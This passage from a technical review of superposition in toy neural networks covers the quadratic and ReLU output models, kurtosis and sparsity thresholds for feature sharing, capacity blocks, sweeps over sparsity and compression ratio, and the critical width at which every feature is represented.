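The two sums resemble the feature benefit and interference of the linear model, but here sparsity changes their relative weight. A rare feature with a variance of 1 must take large values when it is active, so its square varies widely and missing it adds a lot to the loss. The factor k − 1 is the variance of that square. The product of two independent features has a mean square of 1 regardless of sparsity. As features get rarer, missing one therefore adds more to the loss, while a given overlap adds the same amount. The sign of an overlap does not matter, so opposite directions have no special advantage in this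 model.

For two features of importance 1 and a single neuron, dedicating the neuron to one feature gives a loss of k − 1. Splitting it equally, with the best vector lengths, gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). At k = 18, these losses are 17 and 3.6, so sharing is far better. At k = 1.8, the value for uniform inputs that are always active, they are 0.8 and 1.1, so dedicating the neuron is better. At k = 3, both losses are 2.

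The same threshold holds for any number of features. Once each vector has its best length, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is

2 [(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]²

which depends on that feature's own capacity and on nothing else about the allocation. If k is greater than 3, the denominator grows with C_i and returns diminish. At k = 18, the first sliver of capacity is worth 72 times as much as the last. If k is less than 3, returns increase, and the best network dedicates its m dimensions to the m most important features. At exactly 3 the curves are flat, so sharing gains nothing, although with equal importances it does no harm either.

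For k above 3, all the features that share dimensions have the same ratio of squared length to capacity, ‖W_i‖²/C_i. If λ is this ratio, their common marginal benefit θ is 2λ². A feature gets its own dimension if its importance v_i is at least λ, and no capacity if v_i is at most 2λ/(k − 1). Features can therefore share only if their importances are within a factor of (k − 1)/2 of each other, which is 8.5 at k = 18. Importance is on a different scale here than in the ReLU output model because v_i enters the loss squared, so doubling v_i quadruples the loss from missing the feature.

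### From kurtosis to density

Suppose a feature takes a nonzero value z, drawn from a symmetric distribution, with probability p and is zero otherwise. Its second and fourth moments are both p times those of z, so its kurtosis k is the kurtosis of z divided by p. Scherlis and colleagues derive this rule and work out the uniform case. The other rows of the table come from substituting the kurtosis of each row's distribution of z.

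| Values when active | Kurtosis k | Sharing pays when | k at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −a and a | 9/(5p) | p < 0.6 | 18 |
| Either −a or a | 1/p | p < 1/3 | 10 |
| Gaussian with mean 0 | 3/p | p < 1 | 30 |

Density alone therefore doesn't determine whether features should share neurons. At a density of 0.4, uniform features have a kurtosis of 4.5 and should share, while features with values of ±a have a kurtosis of 2.5 and should not. Gaussian features should share even if they are only slightly sparse, because their values already vary enough when they are always active.

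The thresholds of 0.6 and 1/3 are close to those in the previous section for two features in the ReLU output model, which were about 0.57 for uniform values and 1/3 for on/off values. The match is probably partly luck, because the features in that model are never negative and its loss is different. But in both models, the thresholds fall in this order because active values near zero interfere little.

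The requirement that features have mean zero also changes the density at which k passes 3. If active values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the ReLU output model, and the mean is subtracted to meet this requirement, that density is about 0.41, not 0.6. Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold to another model without first specifying the moment, the centring and the objective.

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) shows a similar dependence on the distribution of values in a different kind of network, an autoencoder. When the active values were ±1, the trained encoder was a random rotation below a critical density and had a different structure above it. For Gaussian values, no density satisfies the condition for such a change.

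### One feature among equals

The boundaries have a closed form when one feature has importance V and the other n − 1 have importance 1. For k above 3, the odd feature gets its own dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1) / [(k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)]

and no capacity when

V ≤ 2(n − 1) / [(k − 3)m + 2(n − 1)]

Between these values, it shares. Both expressions come from summing the capacities, setting the total to m and solving for λ. With six features and k = 18 (symmetric uniform values at a density of 0.1), the boundaries are as follows.

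| Width m | No capacity up to V = | Own dimension from V = | Capacity at V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 8.5 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 2.1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 5/6 |

Widening the layer lowers both boundaries. A feature 15% as important as the others gets no capacity in a layer of three neurons but shares dimensions in a layer of five. A feature 1.5 times as important as the others shares dimensions in a layer of three but has its own dimension in a layer of five. Greater sparsity lowers the bottom boundary towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/k, but raises the top boundary to at most (n − 1)/(m − 1) for n features in m dimensions. For six features in three dimensions this limit is 2.5, so a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension at any sparsity.

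### What width decides when features are equal

When features are equally important (V = 1), each has a capacity of m/n if k is above 3. If k is below 3, m features have a dimension each and the rest have none. This threshold is the same at every width, so the distribution of feature values alone determines whether equally important features share dimensions. Width determines how much capacity each feature gets, and it moves the threshold only when features differ in importance.

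Width also affects how much there is to gain. The loss with dedicated dimensions, divided by the loss with equal sharing, is

1 + (k − 3)m / (2n)

At k = 18, sharing cuts the loss by a factor of 4.75 when there are two features per dimension, but only by a factor of 1.75 when there are ten. For sparse, symmetric uniform features, the second term is about 0.9 times m/(np), the width divided by the mean number of active features. So sharing more than halves the loss only if the layer has somewhat more dimensions than the mean number of active features. In narrower layers, sharing is still optimal, but the benefit is small.

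This result carries over only partly to the ReLU output model. In the quadratic model, even the narrowest layer represents all equally important features above the threshold, and their vectors shrink gradually as the layer narrows. At k = 18, each vector's squared length is 0.89 with two features per dimension and 0.49 with ten. Guo and colleagues find that narrow layers of the ReLU output model leave some features out even when all are equally important.

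### The six-feature experiment

Scherlis and colleagues trained their quadratic network with six features and three neurons, gave one feature a different importance from the other five, and plotted its capacity against that importance and the sparsity. The resulting diagram matched the calculated one. When features were dense, the capacity of that feature jumped from 0 to 1, a full dimension, as its importance passed that of the others. When features were sparse, it rose smoothly over a range of importances. The paper gives no details of the training, so readers can infer little from the match about how often individual runs missed the optimum.

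The jump and the band meet at k = 3 and V = 1. Scherlis and colleagues compare this point to the critical point of a physical system, where a line of abrupt changes ends and changes become gradual. The comparison is loose because even in the sparse region, the marginal benefit has kinks where the odd feature starts or stops sharing. Still, the gradual change differs from the result of the two-feature ReLU calculation with fixed weights, where capacity jumped between 0, 1/2 and 1. The difference comes from how the two models arrange their features.

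### Blocks of features

An embedding is efficient if its capacities add up to exactly m. Scherlis and colleagues prove that every efficient embedding consists of blocks, groups of features that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces. In a block of d dimensions, the vectors satisfy

Σ_i W_i W_iᵀ = λI

where the sum runs over the block, I is the identity on its subspace, and λ sets the block's scale. The capacities in the block add up to d, and each feature's squared length is λ times its capacity. Each block can have its own λ.

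A set of vectors that satisfies this equation is called a tight frame. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate one by storing colours in a plane, with red, green and blue as unit vectors 120° apart. The three vectors use all the available capacity, but different colours can still land on the same point. For example, a dark red with intensities (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with intensities (1, 2/3, 2/3). If no colour contains more than two of the three primaries, each point represents only one colour. An efficient arrangement therefore still relies on sparsity to prevent collisions.

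Ivanov and colleagues reach the same structure by a different proof. If capacity is fully used, each feature vector lies in a single eigenspace of the matrix WWᵀ, and the vectors in each eigenspace form a tight frame. In their example of a hand game and a coin, the triangle has eigenvalue λ = 3/2 and the antipodal pair has λ = 2. However, one eigenspace can contain several blocks. For example, ten antipodal pairs of unit vectors in ten dimensions form ten blocks but only one eigenspace, because they all have λ = 2.

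A feature can move into or out of a block gradually. As its vector lengthens relative to the others in the block, its capacity rises and the vector turns away from them. At a capacity of 1, the vector is orthogonal to the rest and forms its own block, and its length no longer affects its capacity. At a capacity of 0, the vector has zero length.

In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large block, because they have the same λ at the optimum. A large block can divide its dimensions among features in any proportions, so capacity changes smoothly. The ReLU output model often forms many small blocks when importances are equal. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this is because features with different capacities in a single block must have different lengths, whereas represented features in the ReLU output model tend to have lengths near 1. Separate blocks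 can be scaled separately, but each must fill a whole number of dimensions. Another reason is probably that the ReLU removes negative interference, which favours putting features in opposite directions.

### Other activation functions

Scherlis and colleagues repeated the six-feature diagrams with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU), for both their own task and Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder. In their own task, they changed the target function along with the activation. The diagrams had the same general shape for all three activations. A feature's capacity changed abruptly between 0 and 1 at mild sparsity, and more smoothly, through a region of sharing, at higher sparsity. This supports the marginal-benefit argument beyond the one case with an exact solution, although all the tests used small networks with independent, known features.

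The odd feature's capacity in the autoencoder stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the feature belonged to an antipodal pair. With three dimensions, but not with five, the feature remained in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

The pair losses from the previous section explain this difference, at least for features that are never negative. Three antipodal pairs hold all six features in three dimensions, with a total loss of p²(5 + V)/6. Giving the important feature its own dimension leaves two dimensions for five features, and two pairs can hold only four. If the network drops the fifth, the total is 2p²/3 + p/3 − p²/4. The three pairs are better as long as

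V < 2/p − 2.5

which is 17.5 at a density of 0.1 and about 198 at 0.01. Where arranging the other five as a pentagon is better than dropping one, the boundary is lower. But even a single active feature causes errors in a pentagon, so for sparse features the boundary still rises roughly as 1/p.

With four or five dimensions, the network can represent all six features without pairing the most important one with another, so that feature should get its own dimension as soon as V exceeds 1. At a density of 0.1, going from three dimensions to four therefore lowers this boundary on V from as much as 17.5 to 1. In the quadratic model at k = 18, the same change lowers it only from 2.1 to 1.5.

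## What sweeps over sparsity and compression ratio have found

The evidence for layers with more than a few features comes from sweeps. Researchers train a separate network at each of many sparsity levels, and sometimes at several compression ratios, then measure the weights. Most sweeps use the ReLU output model with features of equal importance and density.

### Plateaus at one and one half

Elhage and colleagues ran the best-known sweep, with 400 features and 30 dimensions. At each sparsity level, they plotted D*, the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

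With dense features, D* is close to 1. As features get rarer, it drops to 1/2, stays there over a wide range of sparsities, and then falls further. At 1/2, the weights form antipodal pairs, so the 30 dimensions hold about 60 features and the other 340 or so features have no vector. If all 400 had vectors of length 1, D* would be 0.075.

The writer's own rough calculation shows why antipodal pairs persist as density falls. Take five features in two dimensions at a very low density p, so that two features are rarely active together. Two antipodal pairs represent four of the features without error when only one is active, and dropping the fifth adds about p/3 to the loss. In a pentagon with vectors of length 1 and zero biases, each active feature adds 0.31 of its value to both neighbours, for a total loss of about 0.32p, which is almost no better than dropping a feature. A bias of −0.18 and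 squared lengths of 1.2 cut the pentagon's loss to about 0.1p. But the pentagon also makes larger errors than the pairs when two features are active, so it has the lower loss only below a density of roughly 0.15. Plain antipodal pairs are already worth using below a density of 0.57, so they have a wide range before the pentagon overtakes them. The trained five-feature networks fit this estimate, with pairs at a density of 0.2 and a pentagon at 0.1, although their features differed in importance.

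In the same sweep, Elhage and colleagues ran a check that doesn't depend on measuring weights. They looked for the input changes that most damage the output, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. Interference makes the model more vulnerable to such changes, because changing one feature also shifts the readouts of the features that overlap with it. The damage grew more than threefold as superposition formed, and its curve closely followed the number of features per dimension, 1/D*.

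### Why capacities cluster at a few fractions

Elhage and colleagues also plotted the capacity of every feature in every model. For features that have a vector, the values cluster at the fractions listed earlier, from the tetrahedron's 3/4 down to the square antiprism's 3/8. Individual features can therefore jump from one shape to another even where the D* curve is smooth.

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. This is because, if every represented feature has a vector of length 1 and the biases are zero, the feature benefit is fixed and only the interference can vary. Minimising the loss then means spreading points over a sphere, but with a different repulsion formula from the one for electrons.

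However, the match fails for some numbers of points. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If this shape behaved as a single unit, each feature would have a capacity of 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues saw no cluster at that value. The features split into a triangle and an antipodal pair in orthogonal subspaces, the same arrangement as the hand game and coin described earlier. Likewise, seven features in three dimensions split into a pentagon and a pair, with capacities of 2/5 and 1/2 instead of 3/7 each.

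A layer of 30 dimensions thus splits into many small blocks of one, two or three dimensions, and features in different blocks do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the model may learn this structure because interference from many features at once would be especially harmful. They also warn that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly specific to their toy model.

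### Why the number of features hardly matters

Elhage and colleagues say that their choice of n = 400 features and a width of m = 30 makes little difference. The number of features does not matter as long as it is much larger than the width, and doubling the width doubles the number of features that the model represents.

The first half of the claim follows from the loss. A feature with no vector adds p/3 − p²/4 to the loss whatever the other weights are, and it causes no interference. If a layer already leaves some features out, adding more identical ones raises the loss by a constant and doesn't change the best weights. This argument fails once the best solution represents every feature, because n then limits how many features can share. The next section covers that point, which Guo and colleagues studied directly.

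The second half of the claim follows from the block structure. Two copies of a good 30-dimensional arrangement, placed in orthogonal subspaces, make a 60-dimensional arrangement with twice as many features and the same capacities. The larger layer may also allow arrangements that don't split into small blocks, which could be better still. Such arrangements matter most when features are very rare and many small overlaps do little harm, so the claim is more likely to hold on the plateaus than at the sparse end of the curve.

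Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a similar regularity with an extra condition. They say that WᵀW and the biases look alike across experiments when n is large compared with the width and the mean number of active features is small enough. Since that mean is n times p, raising n at fixed p eventually violates the second condition.

### A grid of sparsities and ratios

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) varied the compression ratio as well as the sparsity. Each layer had 20 dimensions, and the data had 20, 40, 80 or 160 features of equal importance, which gives ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Bal tested seven sparsities at each ratio and trained three networks from different random starts for each combination.

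Ratio 1 served as a control. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, so a fully trained network should show no sharing at any sparsity. But after 1,500 training steps in the first sweep, about 8% of the features seemed to share dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. When Bal retrained these networks for 8,000 steps, the sharing disappeared and the loss fell to about zero.

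At a sparsity of 0.99, a feature is active on one input in a hundred, so training rarely gets information about where its vector should point. If training stops early, some vectors still overlap by accident, and the overlaps look like superposition. This error was easy to spot at a compression ratio of 1, where the right answer is known in advance. It would be much harder to spot at higher ratios, where some sharing is expected.

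For ratios above 1, Bal reported the fraction of features that counted as dedicated (D_i above 0.9). The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three networks.

| Sparsity S | Density p | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.07 |
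| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

A layer of 20 dimensions can have at most 20 dedicated features, because capacities cannot add up to more than the width. The first row of the table lists 160, so that figure cannot be a count of the dedicated features in such a layer.

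### What the grid measured

The explanation lies in the formula. Bal prints the measure as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

whereas capacity has ‖W_i‖⁴ in the numerator. The printed number is therefore the capacity divided by the squared length of the feature's vector. The two agree for vectors of length 1 and can be far apart otherwise.

A worked example in the paper suggests that Bal's code computes the printed formula and that the error is more than a typo. Two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has the vector (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶). Bal says the third feature scores 1 and that a unit test enforces this value. The printed formula does give 1, but the feature's actual capacity is about 2 × 10⁻¹². Bal took the example to show that capacity cannot tell a missing feature from a represented one, but that weakness comes mostly from the altered formula.

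With dense features, the best linear solution makes WᵀW an orthogonal projection P. Since P² = P, the denominator of the printed formula equals the numerator, ‖W_i‖², so every feature scores exactly 1, however many features share the layer's dimensions. At ratio 8, the capacities average only 1/8. The entries of 1.00 in the first row therefore come from networks that act as linear projections, and their features may have no dedicated dimensions.

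The same correction changes how to read the last cell, at ratio 8 and a sparsity of 0.99. Every feature there scored about 0.08, below Bal's cut-off of 0.1 for features that might be missing, yet the squared lengths averaged 1.40. Bal described this as a third regime of "diffuse sharing", beside dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs. Multiplying the two numbers gives a capacity of about 0.11. Dividing 20 dimensions equally among 160 features would give each 0.125, so the network represents every feature and shares its dimensions almost evenly. At this ratio, any network that shares its dimensions evenly among all its features scores below 0.1 once its squared lengths exceed 1.25.

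Bal reports a loss of 0.136 in that cell, a figure that doesn't depend on either formula and confirms that the sharing is useful. The formulas for two features give a loss of about 0.40 for twenty antipodal pairs, which would hold 40 features and leave out 120. With features this rare, sharing among many features at once clearly does better than sharing in pairs.

In Bal's table, higher compression ratios need more sparsity before superposition dominates. At a sparsity of 0.3, most features at ratio 2 score below 0.9, while none do at ratios 4 and 8. Bal's text matches these results, but the table's caption says that higher ratios need less sparsity.

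Even that delay probably isn't a property of the best solutions. A network at ratio 4 could copy the ratio-2 solution for half of its features and drop the rest, and it would improve on a linear projection by as much. So if a projection is not the best solution at ratio 2, it is not the best at ratio 4 either. Training may be less likely to move away from the projection at higher ratios because the outputs of a projection that spreads evenly over all the features stay closer to their averages, which leaves the ReLU fewer negative values to correct. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, about 7% are negative at ratio 2 and a sparsity of 0.3, against 2% at ratio 4 and less than 0.2% at ratio 8. The cut-off at 0.9 could also hide small departures from a projection. Shi and colleagues note more generally that phase diagrams from trained networks describe the solutions training reaches,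 while calculations describe the best ones.

The grid still supports several conclusions under the corrected reading. Networks with as many dimensions as features don't share dimensions between features when trained for long enough. At ratios of 2 and above, no network at a density of 0.2 or lower is a linear projection. The columns for ratios 4 and 8 are nearly the same, as expected if the number of features stops mattering once it far exceeds the width. The grid cannot show how many features have dedicated dimensions, because the printed measure does not count them.

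### Larger grids and other recent sweeps

Ivanov and colleagues covered far more combinations, using 3,200 networks at compression ratios from 2 to 64. Because they used the standard formula, their finding that capacities add up to about the width directly tests the constraint on total capacity that Bal's table violates.

They also tested the block structure, in which a feature's capacity is its squared length divided by its block's scale λ. Across 3.3 million features, this relation held best at low sparsity. At high sparsity, the total capacity falls slightly short of the width, and some features spread over several blocks' worth of directions. In Bal's last cell, the 160 capacities of 0.11 also add up to about 18, short of the width of 20.

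Each feature's leverage score is the upper bound on its capacity introduced earlier. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if total capacity is 2% below the width, features whose capacity is at least 20% below their leverage score can hold at most 10% of the summed leverage scores. Their main plots support the capacity budget over a wide range of widths and sparsities, but they don't show where sharing begins because they pool all the runs.

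Other recent toy experiments mostly vary sparsity at a fixed ratio. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used 100 features and 20 dimensions and found more superposition as features got rarer. It used this relation to control how much superposition its models had. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used features per dimension as a baseline for a new measure, but noted that this ratio was never meant as a general measure of superposition.

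### Unequal importance

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. When features were dense, the networks gave each of the five most important features its own dimension. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions in antipodal pairs, and sharing gradually spread to the most important ones. At high sparsity, every feature the networks represented shared dimensions with others, and the networks also used other geometric arrangements and negative biases.

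The formula for two features predicts this order if the network can use only dedicated dimensions and plain antipodal pairs. To add one more feature, the network must pair it with the least important dedicated feature, so that the two share a dimension. This lowers the loss when p < 4r/(2 + 5r), where r is the importance of the new feature divided by that of the feature it is paired with. The densities below are the writer's own calculation, with features numbered from most to least important.

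| New feature | Feature that loses its dimension | Importance ratio r | Happens below density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The most important feature keeps its own dimension down to a density of 0.07, well below the density at which features 5 and 6 start to share. The last rows are the least certain, because at those densities shapes such as the pentagon can do better than pairs.

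Elhage and colleagues found essentially the same pattern, rescaled, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before. The formula fits this case too. The first pair appears below a density of 0.55 and the last dimension switches to holding a pair below 0.03, so the changes cover a similar range in 20 smaller steps.

When features differ in importance, the network also drops those below a sharp cut-off. Bal trained a network with 32 features and 8 dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, with each feature again 0.9 times as important as the one before. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10, so the cut-off fell at about a tenth of the top feature's importance. Eight dimensions hold 16 features at one antipodal pair each, so some dimensions must have held more than two features. At least six of the nine most important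 features formed nearly exact antipodal pairs with each other.

### Unequal frequency

In the pentagon experiment of Elhage and colleagues, described earlier, making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it. As the feature became rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it, and eventually the pentagon became two antipodal pairs that excluded it.

The switch happens because the benefit of representing the fifth feature falls in proportion to its frequency, while the other four interfere with each other in the pentagon however rare the fifth becomes. They would interfere much less in pairs. The rough calculation used for the plateau at 1/2 puts the switch at a factor between 2.5 and 3, close to the factor of about 2.5 in the trained networks.

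Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave every feature a different frequency. Jain trained eight networks with five features and two dimensions for each of four scenarios. None of the networks represented all five features, and many represented three.

Jain also trained larger networks, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, and listed the Frobenius norm ‖W‖ for each scenario. The square of this norm is roughly the number of represented features, as in D*, so the last column is easier to interpret.

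| Scenario | ‖W‖ | ‖W‖², roughly the features represented |
|---|---|---|
| All features equally sparse | 7.55 | 57 |
| More important features more frequent | 4.98 | 25 |
| More important features rarer | 6.6 | 44 |
| Frequencies assigned at random | 5.75 | 33 |
| Equal importance, unequal frequencies | 6.43 | 41 |

When the important features were also the frequent ones, several of them had dedicated dimensions, and the network represented the fewest features in total. When the important features were the rarest, every represented feature shared dimensions with others. Both results fit the two-feature calculation, in which collisions add more to the loss as features become more frequent and important.

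Jain concluded that a network will most likely represent more features when sparsity is uniform. The table is weak evidence for this because the post does not give the average sparsity in each scenario. An uneven set with many frequent features would leave room for fewer features even if the unevenness itself had no effect.

The most surprising result came from the last scenario, where the networks left out the most frequent features when all features were equally important. The pentagon experiment had left out the rarest. One reader suggested in the comments that frequent features need too much of a dimension to be worth keeping. Another suggested a compatible explanation, that a feature present on nearly every input could end up in the bias.

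Dropping the rarest features adds the least loss. The added loss rises with density up to 2/3 and then falls, so dropping a feature that is always active adds no more loss than dropping one that is active a third of the time. More frequent features also collide with a partner more often.

Consider three equally important features in one dimension, one always active and the other two active on 20% of inputs. The writer's calculation, with the same fixed weights as before, gives these losses:

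| What the dimension holds | What the network drops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The two rare features, as a pair | The constant feature | 0.097 |
| The constant feature alone | Both rare features | 0.113 |
| The constant feature and one rare feature, as a pair | The other rare feature | 0.123 |

Dropping the constant feature is best unless its density falls below about 0.88, in which case keeping it is better. This would explain Jain's result if the missing features were active on most inputs, but the post does not report how often they were active.

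Ivanov and colleagues also mixed sparsities between 0.1 and 0.9 in a network with 1,024 features and 256 dimensions. They report the same proportionality between capacity and squared length as when sparsity was uniform, so the block structure does not seem to require features to be equally frequent.

### Correlated and anticorrelated features

All these calculations assume that features occur independently. An antipodal pair's loss depends on the probability q that its two members are active together. With equal importances and uniform values, the pair's loss is q/3, and the loss from dropping one member is still p/3 − p²/4. For independent features q is p², which gives the familiar threshold of 0.57. The pair makes no errors if its members are never active together (q = 0), but it is worse than dropping one of them at every density if they are always active together (q = p).

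Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent four features, grouped into two pairs, in two dimensions. When the features in a pair were always active together but had independent values, the networks gave them orthogonal directions. When only one feature in a pair could be active at a time, the networks put the two in opposite directions.

The tendency toward orthogonal directions holds in larger layers. In one case, a network represented 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 10, and those within a group were active together. The network made the features within each group nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between groups. The layer as a whole was in superposition, but a researcher who looked only at inputs where one group was active would have seen hardly any superposition.

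Two dimensions don't have room for this when there are six features in three pairs. The networks placed the members of each pair side by side in a hexagon, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues say independent features will not form. Side-by-side vectors add to each other's outputs, but only when both outputs should be positive, so the error is smaller than when opposite vectors cancel.

If space is tighter still, the network merges the two features, representing their sum and discarding their difference, as principal component analysis would. When two features are always active together and share one dimension, outputting their average for both gives a loss of p/12, a quarter of an antipodal pair's loss. At any density p below 1, this is also less than the loss from dropping one feature.

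Whether a group merges depends on how often the other groups are active. Elhage and colleagues varied the density in the six-feature case and counted the merged groups.

| Density | Solution |
|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | No groups merged, features in a hexagon |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One group merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two groups merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three groups merged |
| 0.5 or more | Closest to principal component analysis |

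Merging two features loses the difference between them every time they are active, regardless of which other groups are active. Keeping them separate crowds the layer, which matters mainly when several groups are active at once. The crowding therefore matters less as the groups get rarer, and at a density of 0.05 the two-dimensional layer represents all six features separately.

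## The width at which every feature is represented

As long as a layer leaves some features out, the number it represents depends on its width and on how rare the features are, but not on the total number in the data. If the layer keeps getting wider, it must eventually represent every feature. Guo and colleagues looked for the width at which this happens in the ReLU output model, using many more features than most of the sweeps above.

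### Ten thousand identical features

In their main experiment, 50 of 10,000 features were active on average. They trained networks of many widths for 30,000 steps each, drawing fresh data at every step. Each network started with feature vectors of length 1 in random directions, so no feature had a built-in advantage.

In narrow layers, the features still split into two groups. The vectors in one group had nearly equal lengths of around 1, and those in the other shrank to almost nothing. The biases split in the same way. In wider layers the first group was larger, and above a certain width all 10,000 features had vectors of nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues define the critical width, m*, as the smallest width at which the lengths form one cluster instead of two. The representation is partial below m* and full above it.

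The change can be tracked with r/n, the participation ratio divided by the number of features. It is below 1 in narrow layers and rises continuously to 1 at m*. The boundary is perfectly sharp only in the limit where m and Ē are both large but much smaller than n. Across ten random seeds in several settings, r/n and the loss barely changed, so the size of each group does not depend on the random starting point.

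A network can represent some features and drop others, even when the features are identical, because dropping a feature removes its interference and makes the other readouts cleaner. Shortening every vector by the same factor would leave each readout as noisy as before, since it reduces the signal and the interference together.

### Both phases involve sharing

Even when a layer represents only some of the features, those features can share dimensions. In the main experiment, the number of represented features, r, was greater than the layer width, m, at every width, and r/m was highest around the critical width.

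A short argument from Guo and colleagues shows why a network with rare, independent features should never stop at dedicated dimensions. Suppose m features have a dimension each and at least one other feature has no vector. Give that feature a vector opposite to one of the dedicated ones. The other m − 1 features are orthogonal to both members of the new pair, so nothing changes for them. The loss falls by the cost of dropping a feature, which is

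p(v̄² + σ²) − p²v̄²

where v̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of a feature's value when it is active. The loss rises only through inputs where both members of the pair are active, which have probability p². For sufficiently rare features, a saving proportional to p always outweighs an error proportional to p².

With values between 0 and 2, the saving is 4p/3 − p² and the added error is 4p²/3. At the experiment's density of 0.005, the saving is about 200 times the added error. Both amounts are four times those in the two-feature calculation, where values went up to 1, so the threshold density is still 4/7.

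The argument rules out pure dedication but doesn't prove that pairs are the best alternative. It applies only when the two features rarely occur together, as is the case for independent rare features. For such features, the critical width separates partial sharing from full sharing, and dedicated dimensions are never best at widths below n.

### What dropping and representing a feature cost

The boundary's position depends on how two increases in the loss compare. Dropping a rare feature with values between 0 and 2 adds about 4p/3 to the loss, or 0.0067 at a density p of 0.005, regardless of the width.

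The downside of representing a feature comes from crosstalk, the total interference in its readout from all the other active features. If every feature has a vector, the variance of the crosstalk is approximately the product of the mean number of active features Ē, the mean square of an active value (4/3 here), and the mean squared cosine between two feature vectors.

The capacity budget limits how small that last number can be. If r vectors of equal length share m dimensions, their average capacity is at most m/r, and it follows that the mean squared cosine is at least

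(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound, a 1974 result about correlations between signals. When r is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, which is also the value for random directions. Guo and colleagues trained a variant of the model whose vectors must all have the same length, and these vectors reached the bound. The variance of the crosstalk is therefore about 4Ē/(3m). With 50 active features and 1,000 dimensions, its standard deviation is 0.26, compared with an average active value of 1.

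On a typical input, 9,950 of the 10,000 features are inactive and should output zero. A negative bias of a few standard deviations removes most of the crosstalk from their outputs, but it also lowers the outputs of the 50 active features. Lengthening the vectors only partly corrects this, because it raises each output in proportion to the feature's value, while the bias lowers every output by the same amount. For values between 0 and 2, it removes three quarters of the squared error that the bias causes.

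*The Persian Rug* shows this compromise in a trained network with 512 features at a density of 4.5%. Its model has separate matrices for encoding and decoding. The diagonal entries of their product correspond to squared lengths in the ReLU output model. These entries were all close to 1.29, and the biases were all close to −0.18.

If the crosstalk is normally distributed and features are very rare, the best bias is about √(2 log(n/Ē)) standard deviations below zero, where log is the natural logarithm. For 50 active features out of 10,000, that is 3.3 standard deviations, a level that crosstalk exceeds in fewer than one readout in a thousand. Multiplying the density Ē/n, the crosstalk variance 4Ē/(3m) and the remaining quarter of the squared bias, ½ log(n/Ē), gives the cost of representing one feature:

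L_rep ≈ (2/3) · (Ē²/(nm)) · log(n/Ē)

This loss falls in proportion to 1/m. It grows almost as the square of Ē, because having more active features increases both the crosstalk and the number of outputs the bias distorts.

### From two costs to one width

Representing a feature costs as much as dropping it when

(2/3) · (Ē²/(nm)) · log(n/Ē) = (4/3) · Ē/n

which gives m = ½ Ē log(n/Ē). At this width, however, full representation is not yet the best solution, because each represented feature also adds crosstalk to all the others. With r features represented, the error on each one is proportional to r, so their total error is proportional to r². Adding one more feature therefore raises the loss by twice that feature's own error, and the layer must be twice as wide before this is worthwhile:

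m* ≈ Ē log(n/Ē)

For other distributions of active values, the right-hand side is multiplied by 4σ²/(v̄² + σ²), which equals 1 when the values are uniform between 0 and 2.

By the same calculation, a narrower layer represents m/(p log(1/p)) features. This number doubles when the width doubles and doesn't depend on n, and Elhage and colleagues had observed both properties in their sweep. A layer represents every feature once it is wide enough for this number to reach n.

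The table applies the formula to 10,000 features.

| Mean active features Ē | Density p | log(n/Ē) | Estimated m* | Features per dimension at m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 69 | 145 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 5.3 | 265 | 38 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 461 | 22 |
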